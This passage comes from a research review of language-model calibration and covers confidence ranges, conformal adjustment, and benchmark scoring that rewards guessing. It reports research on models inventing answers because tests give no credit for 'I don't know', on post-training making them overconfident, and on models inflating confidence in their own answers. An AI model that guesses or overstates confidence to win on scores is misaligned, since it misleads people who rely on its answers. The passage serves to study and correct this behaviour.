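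A range can also be wide and in the wrong place. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted how well various algorithms would perform. GPT-5's ranges contained the true result 15.4% of the time and Gemini 3's 13.0%, compared with 36.5% for randomly chosen ranges. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' actual confidence intervals, but those intervals allow only for variation in an algorithm's measured performance, and someone who has to guess that performance needs a much wider range.

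The width of a range is most useful when readers can use it to judge which estimates to trust. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models, including o4-mini, for full probability distributions for 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The distributions were about as useful as five random samples from the data, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Qin and Andriushchenko found a clearer link, with wider ranges where estimates were worse. But they measured error from the middle of the range, so a wide range will often have a large error by construction. For example, the middle of a range from 1 to 1,000 is about 500, even if the true value is 30.

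### People's ranges

These models still do better than people, whose 90% ranges usually contain the truth less than half the time, but the people and models answered different questions. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), online participants answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and believed they had answered 70% correctly, which made them less overconfident than every model of similar accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether models or people would be more overprecise if both gave ranges for the same questions.

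Models, like people, tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age, asked them to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years. On average, the models gave a 34.2% probability that their guess was within one year, but the probability based on US life tables was 9.6%. For wider ranges, the models' probabilities tended to be too low. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes with difficulty, but not enough.

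### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call the perception tunnel. They assume that a model has inferred a sensible probability distribution for the answer but perceives only one continuous slice of it each time someone asks. The slice has a random position and contains a share *b* of the total probability. The model treats this slice as the whole distribution.

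The prediction takes one step. A range stated at level *c* contains a share *c* of what the model perceives. What it perceives is a share *b* of everything, so the range contains only *b* × *c* of the full distribution. If that distribution is well calibrated, coverage will be *b* × *c* too. Coverage can then never exceed *b*, however much certainty the prompt demands. Setting *b* to 0.65, close to the level at which coverage stalled, gives:

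| Stated level | Predicted coverage | GPT-4o-mini's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The fit is decent, given that with 500 questions chance alone could move each observed figure by about four points either way. But the value of *b* came from the data, and a simpler account fits slightly better. In that account, GPT-4o-mini gave the same ranges whatever level the prompt stated, so its coverage would be about 62% at all three levels. These levels are too close together to distinguish the two accounts. A test at 50% would distinguish them, because the tunnel predicts coverage of 32.5% there and the simpler account still predicts 62%.

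The simpler account doesn't hold for newer models. Qin and Andriushchenko tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at confidence levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. As the level rose, the models' ranges widened too little, and the shortfall grew. The tunnel theory predicts this, but so would many other theories of overconfidence. It is also hard to refute, because *b* can differ from one question to the next. And because the slice is the only source of error in the theory, it can't explain ranges that were in the wrong place to begin with, like those for the algorithms.

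The theory suggests a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times and combine the ends of the ranges. The lower end of a 90% range should sit at the 5th percentile of the full distribution, the point with 5% of the probability below it. If *b* = 0.65, the lower end in a single reply sits 5% of the way into a slice that may start anywhere from 0 to 0.35, so it falls somewhere between the 3.25th and the 38.25th percentile, with every position equally likely. The 5th percentile of many such lower ends is 0.0325 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.05, which is the 5th percentile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any value of *b*, and the same logic applies to the upper end.

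They did not report results for this method. A 99% range would require the lowest 0.5% of replies, and so hundreds of queries per question. The method also works only if the errors differ from one reply to the next. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models tend to err together on the same Fermi questions, which limits how much combining their estimates can help.

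### Reading the range from token probabilities

Researchers can also get a wider range by using the probabilities the model computes while writing instead of the range it states. Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reply with a single whole number and recorded the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. Starting with the most likely number, they added up the probabilities until the total passed the target level, then used the lowest and highest numbers included as the range.

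Coverage rose to 85% at the 90% level, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%, so the probabilities reflected much more uncertainty than the stated ranges. Part of the difference may come from the format, though, because the model could reason briefly before stating a range but not before giving a single number. Epstein and colleagues suggest that writing out one line of reasoning makes a model more confident in its conclusion.

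Better coverage did not always improve the Winkler score. At the 90% level, the score worsened from 27.92 to 33.32, so the extra width and the remaining misses added more to it than the better coverage removed. At 99%, it improved from 237.57 to 191.03. The method takes little compute, but it needs access to token probabilities, which the other two companies did not provide in enough detail.

### Conformal adjustment

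*Conformal adjustment* corrects a model's ranges by measuring how far they miss on questions with known answers:

1. Collect the model's ranges for *n* calibration questions.
2. For each one, record how far the truth lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and pick the one in position *c* × (*n* + 1), rounded up, where *c* is the target level.
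4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance.

With nine calibration questions and a 90% target, the position in the list of distances, ordered from smallest to largest, is 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9, which is the largest distance. If that distance is four powers of ten, a new range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ widens by that much at each end, to 10⁸ to 10¹⁸.

This works even if the model's ranges are very poor. The distance for a tenth question is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the widened range contains the truth at least 90% of the time. On FermiEval's test questions, the adjustment brought all three models close to their stated confidence levels.

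The argument requires the new question to be *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the odds. Questions are exchangeable if they come from a random split of one collection. The guarantee no longer applies when a method calibrated on Science Olympiad questions is used to estimate a building budget.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all questions. The method adds the same margin to every range, so it can make ranges for easy questions needlessly wide while leaving those for hard questions too narrow. With such a margin, the models' ranges in Qin and Andriushchenko's test could have reached 90% coverage overall while still missing far more than 10% of the largest values. The method cannot correct a faulty answer key either, because it would widen the ranges until they contained the key's figure for the pennies.

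Adjusting ranges to reach a high coverage level can make them very wide. For 99% coverage with 500 calibration questions, the margin is the fifth-largest miss, which can be huge because FermiEval includes answers as extreme as 10¹⁰⁰. The adjustment improved GPT-4o-mini's score from 237.57 to 108.98 (lower is better). But if about 1% of the adjusted ranges still missed, that score equals the average width plus twice the average size of those misses, so one or the other must have been tens of powers of ten. A range that spans thirty powers of ten may well be honest, but it is too wide to be useful. At the 90% level, where the margin is only the fiftieth-largest miss, the score fell from 27.92 to 20.78.

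### An exact date when only the year is known

An unsupported exact date is also a range that is too narrow, because "22 March 1958" covers one day while "1958" covers 365.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT in December 2023 when Mark Bils was born. It answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right. Tests usually accept only the most exact answer, so a model that gives just the correct year gets no credit.

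Yona and colleagues added less exact answers to those accepted as correct for about 12,000 questions. When the question is where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, for example, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England all count as correct, with more credit for the more exact answers. Accepting the less exact answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about five points, because the models rarely gave them.

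The researchers then sampled several replies and had a model state what they had in common, a method they call DRAG. For the three Bils dates, the common answer is "1958". With DRAG, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points, and accuracy stayed fairly high even for obscure people and places. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of that accuracy may come from guessing. A model that has no information about someone with a Russian-sounding name can still answer "Russia" and will often be right.

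Later methods set a target for how often the vaguer answer must be true. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) group a model's sampled answers by starting with the most common one and adding its nearest neighbours. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often than 2019, because a short claim can describe neighbouring years. A model then writes a claim that covers the whole group, and calibration questions determine how large the group must be to meet the target. A 7-billion-parameter model using this method was more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions, but the comparison favours the smaller model because vaguer claims are easier to get right.

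A long text mixes claims the model can support with others it can't. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split a text into single claims and had the model rate its confidence in each. When confidence fell below a threshold, the model wrote a series of vaguer versions, and the program kept the most specific one that passed. Their motivating example is an error in Google's 2023 demonstration of its chatbot Bard. Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, a claim that would have been true without the words "very first".

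One way to measure how much information a vaguer claim keeps is to count the people it could describe. Of about 12.4 million people in the database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim would keep none.

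Making claims vaguer worked better than deleting them for all five models tested. GPT-5.2's biographies had an average error rate of 7.5% with vaguer claims and 11.6% with deletions, across different amounts of retained information. The advantage over simpler methods was less consistent. Just asking GPT-5.2 to revise its own answer worked about as well on general questions (a difference of 0.04 points) but was 11 points worse on biographies. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) applies similar claim-by-claim control to agents.

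All of these methods edit or combine answers after the model has written them. Ellinger and Groh instead trained four open-weight models to choose the right level of detail themselves, using as the target the most exact value on which their sampled answers agreed. The table gives their scores for dates of birth and death on the logarithmic scale described earlier, multiplied by 100 (so a wrong answer loses 100):

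| Model | Before training | Cut to one fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

The middle column shows the results of a crude rule that cuts every date to the year, or to the century for the smallest model. The level was chosen afterwards to give the best score. Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, so about a third of its answers had the right year but the wrong day or month. Training clearly worked better than the rule for Ministral and Qwen, but the rule worked better for Gemma, the largest model.

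Gemma also did worse after training on other kinds of question. An automatic judge preferred the untrained model's answer in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these the untrained model had declined to answer while the trained one had answered wrongly. Ellinger and Groh suspect that their threshold, agreement among 16 of 20 samples, taught Gemma to answer when it should have abstained, but they did not retrain it with a stricter one.

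## Exam-style scoring that rewards guessing

Ellinger and Groh took off a point for each wrong date, so a model that was unsure of a birthday did better to decline. Most tests of language models have no such penalty. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that this is a large part of why models still guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, added an experiment on the remedy they had proposed. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining leaves a model inclined to make up facts it has never seen, and that the inclination survives later training because developers compete on scores that reward it.

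### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true:

1. Take all the plausible texts on some subject and divide them into valid texts and errors.
2. Build a test in which half the examples come from the training text (assumed to be free of errors) and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the judge. It passes a text if it would write that text with a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors), and otherwise rejects it.
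4. Compare the judge's mistakes with the errors the model makes when it writes.

The result is a lower bound on the model's errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's mistake rate) − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text that falls above it.

The judge can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a false text, the model must write that text fairly often. If it rejects a true one, the model has given that text too little probability. A calibrated model must still assign the missing probability to texts below the threshold, and too few of those are true to account for it, so most of it goes to errors.

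Suppose the model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the true one, so its mistake rate is 0.5. Because no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

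A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text always gives a date, the model's δ is 1 and the bound no longer constrains its error rate. Pretraining discourages this behavior. When δ is large, rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would predict the training text better, so training tends to reduce δ.

The floor on birthday errors described earlier, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text, follows from this result. The model may well remember those birthdays, but Alan Turing devised a way to use such one-time cases to estimate how many it has never seen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%.

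The full bound subtracts some corrections from that share:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

N is the number of examples in the training data. If the share seen once is 20% and δ is zero, the floor is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of roughly the share seen once, so for large N the floor could not be much higher.

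The birthday argument covers only facts that follow no pattern. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so the argument predicts that models will invent few references, yet they have been notorious for doing so. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models that store titles poorly. They give a similar explanation for counting errors. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 spelled the word out and found one.

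The theory also does not imply that a finished product has to guess. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything.

### The arithmetic of a guess

Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which is never lower than the score for declining to answer.

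Now let a wrong answer cost L points. The guess is worth p − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set that expression equal to t and solve for the penalty:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

| Confidence needed, t | Penalty for an error | Value of a guess that is 30% likely to be right | Value of a guess that is 80% likely to be right |
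|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

At t = 0.75, for example, a model that answers when it is 30% sure gains an average of 0.3 points from right answers and loses 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from wrong ones. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2 in one place, but its formula gives 3.) Awarding t points for "I don't know" and none for an error creates the same incentive to decline whenever the chance of being right is below t.

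Kalai and colleagues mention several exams for people that penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Tests for language models mostly don't penalise wrong answers. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", among them GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some made-up facts may get 5 or 6.

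Two OpenAI models show how such scoring can mislead. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave it to GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would count:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
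| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was more accurate when both models were told to guess. It then answered another 62% of the question set, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. It would therefore have been right on roughly one in ten of the questions it had declined, so declining them was sensible at almost any penalty for wrong answers.

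### Telling the model how errors count

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. Most earlier tests with penalties applied them afterwards, without telling the model. A model can't match its caution to an unstated penalty, so one suited to a small penalty will lose to a more cautious one when the penalty is large. If the rule is stated, a single model can in principle score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it declines to answer. They also propose adding the rule to the benchmarks developers already use, because a few separate tests for made-up facts would be outweighed by the many that reward guessing.

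The Nature paper tests whether open rubrics would make a simple remedy for guessing look worth adopting. A model answers each question twice, independently. The same model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first, and if not, it says "I don't know". In February 2026 the researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four models. Each cell gives the average score per question without the check, then with it:

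| Model | Rule not stated, errors cost 0 | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

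The first two columns imply that the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%. But it lowered accuracy by seven points, so a developer judged on accuracy would have left it out. When the rule was stated, the check helped every model at every penalty tested.

That last result is weaker than it looks for the case where errors carry no penalty. There the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of two answers and never declines, so it could hardly lose accuracy by declining. They had a reason for the switch, since a model gains nothing by answering "I don't know" when errors aren't penalized, but the third column therefore doesn't test the same remedy as the first.

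The penalty itself also accounted for much of the gain. When errors lost a point, the check raised every score, whether or not the prompt stated the rule. Stating the rule also helped without the check, raising the four models' scores at that penalty by 0.11 on average, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The safety prompt in Handler and colleagues' medical exams worked in a similar way, by telling models that withholding judgement was safer than guessing.

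The models knew the rule but did not follow it well. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the instructions required 75% confidence. With one exception, the models declined more often as the required confidence rose, but not nearly often enough.

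Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a practical objection to open rubrics: people rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model that behaves well when told "errors cost three points" may still guess when someone simply asks a question. They reply that developers would struggle to agree on a hidden penalty, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A stated penalty at least makes the grading fair, even if the number is arbitrary. This is a reasonable defence of the tests, but it doesn't explain how a model should work out the stakes in ordinary use.

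### Questions with more than one meaning

The theory covers questions that have a right answer the model may not know. The 2025 paper explicitly excludes unclear questions. In its example, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or the reply is false, so the theory can't count the reply as an error.

Part of the argument still applies to clarifying questions. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" or "Which film do you mean?" discourages both responses equally. This would help explain why the models Su and Cardie tested almost never asked for clarification.

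The remedy of penalizing errors carries over less well to ambiguous questions. If the confidence threshold t is 0.75, a model that is 50% sure the user means the 1967 *Jungle Book* should decline to name a voice actor. But if it knows the answer for all three films, it would do better to list them or ask which one the user means. A scheme with only three outcomes (right, wrong and no answer) gives a useful clarifying question the same score as a refusal.

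In the Nature paper's opening example, the researchers asked three chatbots in November 2025 "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three invented expansions, among them "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They write that a reliable assistant would have said it didn't know or asked for more context. Asking for context is clearly better for someone who has come across the letters in a particular document, but neither version of the scoring would reward a model for doing so.

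Kalai and colleagues say they kept the three outcomes simple on purpose, and they would like future tests to handle hedges such as "I would guess". They also note that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad.

### Whether developers train on these scores

The argument can explain how models behave only if benchmark scores affect how developers build them. Kalai and colleagues say they do, because developers choose data, model designs and training methods partly by how the resulting models score. But their review of ten benchmarks is evidence of how tests are graded, not of what happens in training. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the 2025 paper, also by Kalai and colleagues, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

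If a laboratory trains a model on graded tasks and rewards only right answers, guessing earns more on average than not answering, so the model should learn to guess. If the laboratory only compares a few finished versions and releases the one with the highest score, the pressure to guess is much weaker. Human raters may also encourage guessing. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that raters prefer an answer that looks complete over a clarifying question, in which case models would go on guessing even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

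GPT-5-mini is mixed evidence for the theory. Its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than its predecessor's, which illustrates that accuracy can favour the model that guesses more, but OpenAI released it anyway. Developers also report scores that penalise errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Accuracy tables evidently don't force developers to build models that always guess, though they may well put cautious models at a disadvantage.

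A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with plain scoring and one with scoring that penalises wrong answers, and compare how often each guessed. The Nature experiment involved no training, but studies that reward calibrated confidence during training come closer.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

The best-known current test that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models answer from memory, without searching. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but omits the size of the penalty, so it discloses only part of the rubric.

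The main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and divides by the number of questions:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

A model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure. Declining scores zero, and so does a correct but less exact answer, such as "25" when the key says 24.8.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is easy to misread:

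hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + declined)

This is the share of non-correct responses that were wrong answers. It is neither the share of all questions a model gets wrong nor the share of its answers that are wrong. In the launch results from November 2025, the last two columns differ a great deal. The wrong answers follow from the other two figures, which come from the paper and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement:

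| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the models in the launch announcement, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5's rate of 81% means that when it failed to give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. It doesn't mean that four out of five of its answers were false.

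The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. If an improved version correctly answers 20 of the questions the first one declined, the rate becomes 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, though it still gives 30 wrong answers. Conversely, a model that gets very few questions right can have a low rate if it declines most of the others. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%. To get that rate, it must have declined or partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right.

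### Current models when errors cost a point

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the metric and suggest a half-point penalty as one alternative, but the ranking could equally be a fair assessment of the other 33 models.

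Scores have since risen considerably. In October 2026 the company released a revised set of 3,000 questions, dropping ones that had been too easy for models. This lowered most scores. On this set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, but was wrong on about 22%, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Fable would score higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. Carbon looks better for most uses where someone relies on the answer, while Fable suits a user who can easily check each answer.

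Carbon leads the models of a year earlier because its definite answers are more accurate. About 93% of them were right, compared with about 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus at the launch. The two models left similar shares of questions unanswered or only partly answered, about 37% for Carbon and about 33% for Opus. They faced different questions, but the newer set was meant to be harder, so Carbon both knows more and is much better at picking the questions to answer.

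Caution alone isn't enough for a high net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard (4%) but isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

These results don't measure how models handle unclear questions, because the company tries to remove such questions. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the original set and revised or dropped anything ambiguous. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A model could therefore top this leaderboard even if it silently chooses one reading whenever a question is ambiguous.

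Kalai and colleagues wanted the main scoreboards to penalize errors, and this has happened to a limited extent. For version 4.0 of its headline Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know", and added AA-Omniscience, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. In the current version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

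For a model that gets half of these questions right and a quarter wrong, the two weights together make a guess worthwhile only if it is more than about 67% likely to be right, compared with 50% under the net score. But another 10% of the index comes from a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, in which models are asked to state their confidence and then scored only on whether the answer is right.

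## Stated confidence and the effect of post-training

The confidence figures that models must give on Humanity's Last Exam could be nearly as useful to users as the answers. If the figures were well calibrated, users could tell which answers to check.

Early results suggested that models could supply such numbers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them only pretrained. The models chose between lettered options, and the researchers took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. They did worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because they chose it too rarely, as later models did on the altered medical exams.

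### Before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on a model trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and its calibration looked very poor. In this kind of post-training, people compare replies, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

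OpenAI trained GPT-4 in the same two stages, and researchers often cite the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as also showing that calibration was good after pretraining and worse after post-training. The report gives no details of the training method, so outsiders could not tell which part worsened calibration. GPT-4's confidence was still far more informative than GPT-3.5's. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on questions from the US medical licensing exams, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability.

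A more detailed comparison came in June 2026. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, took six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each available both before and after post-training. They measured confidence in four ways on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the expected calibration error averaged over the six models, where 0 is perfect:

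| Source of the confidence figure | Before post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an option is right | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training made calibration worse on every measure, but raised accuracy by about five points. The chat format, which marks who wrote each message, accounted for only about 0.03 of the increase in the first row. The error in that row rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, so the damage seems to depend a lot on how a developer does the post-training.

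The pretrained models were also bad at stating their confidence in words or percentages. They had little training in rating answers on request, and in the test they had to rate all four options separately. Post-training therefore can't be the only reason stated confidence is unreliable.

### Why post-training might cause overconfidence

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration even though calibration is not an explicit objective. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an argument similar to the one Kalai and colleagues use for pretraining errors. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of the top answer on all those questions would improve the model's predictions of its training text. Training should find an improvement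 that simple, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it responds.

Preference training removes this pressure, because the reward depends on which replies people like. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. The pretrained version was fairly well calibrated, as was a version further trained to predict the text of example conversations. A third version, trained on example conversations and then on people's preferences between replies, was much less well calibrated. This is only one family of models, but the comparison suggests that preference training harms calibration more than learning to chat does.

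Reward models may give higher scores to confident replies whether or not the replies are correct, which would train the language model to sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues credit this finding to a 2025 study by Leng and others.

The second proposed mechanism is *typicality bias*, a preference among raters for text that feels familiar. Suppose a reply's rating rises by α for each unit increase in its log probability under the pretrained model. RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the pretrained model. Other things being equal, the best policy under that reward is

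new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

The exponent is greater than 1, so likely replies become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. If a pretrained model would name Sterling Holloway as the snake's voice in 50% of its replies, Scarlett Johansson in 30% and Jim Cummings in 20%, an exponent of 2.5 changes these shares to 72%, 20% and 7%. The model's replies look much more confident, even though it has no new information about the films.

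Raising the temperature to 2.5 would exactly reverse this change. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF model's calibration largely recovered at this temperature on three different tests. If this kind of sharpening occurred, a single correction should work on several tests. The result doesn't show that a preference for familiar text caused the sharpening, since Kadavath and colleagues attribute it more generally to training that concentrates the model's output on whatever earns the most reward. The two explanations are hard to separate because correct answers also tend to be familiar.

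Neither mechanism implies that all post-training harms calibration. Michael and colleagues asked post-trained models to guess people's age at death. The five marketed as reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5% and were right 54.2% of the time, while the six chat models stated 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. However, the task suits models that can work through a calculation, since the true probability follows from public life tables that they may have seen in training.

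### Confidence in a model's own answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of the four options already filled in, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for every option, so the "own" answers included ones the model would not have chosen.

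Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured it. Since only one of the four options can be right, confidence across them should total 100%. It totaled roughly 198% to 315% for the model's own answers and 135% to 243% for the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher for its own answers.

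The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had good reason to give it. That inference is sensible when the model chose the answer, but here someone else had supplied it. The wording may also have contributed, because one prompt used "your answer" and the other "the answer". Whatever the cause, the result counts against simple flattery as the explanation, since flattery would have led to higher ratings for the user's answers.

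The remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's and then ask the model to rate it. This lowered the calibration error by an average of 0.10 to 0.26 on the original test. Much of the gain probably comes from the ratings being lower, which helps when three of the four options are wrong. The ratings for the four options still added up to more than 100%, so the models remained overconfident about answers attributed to the user.

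### Words, refusals and numbers

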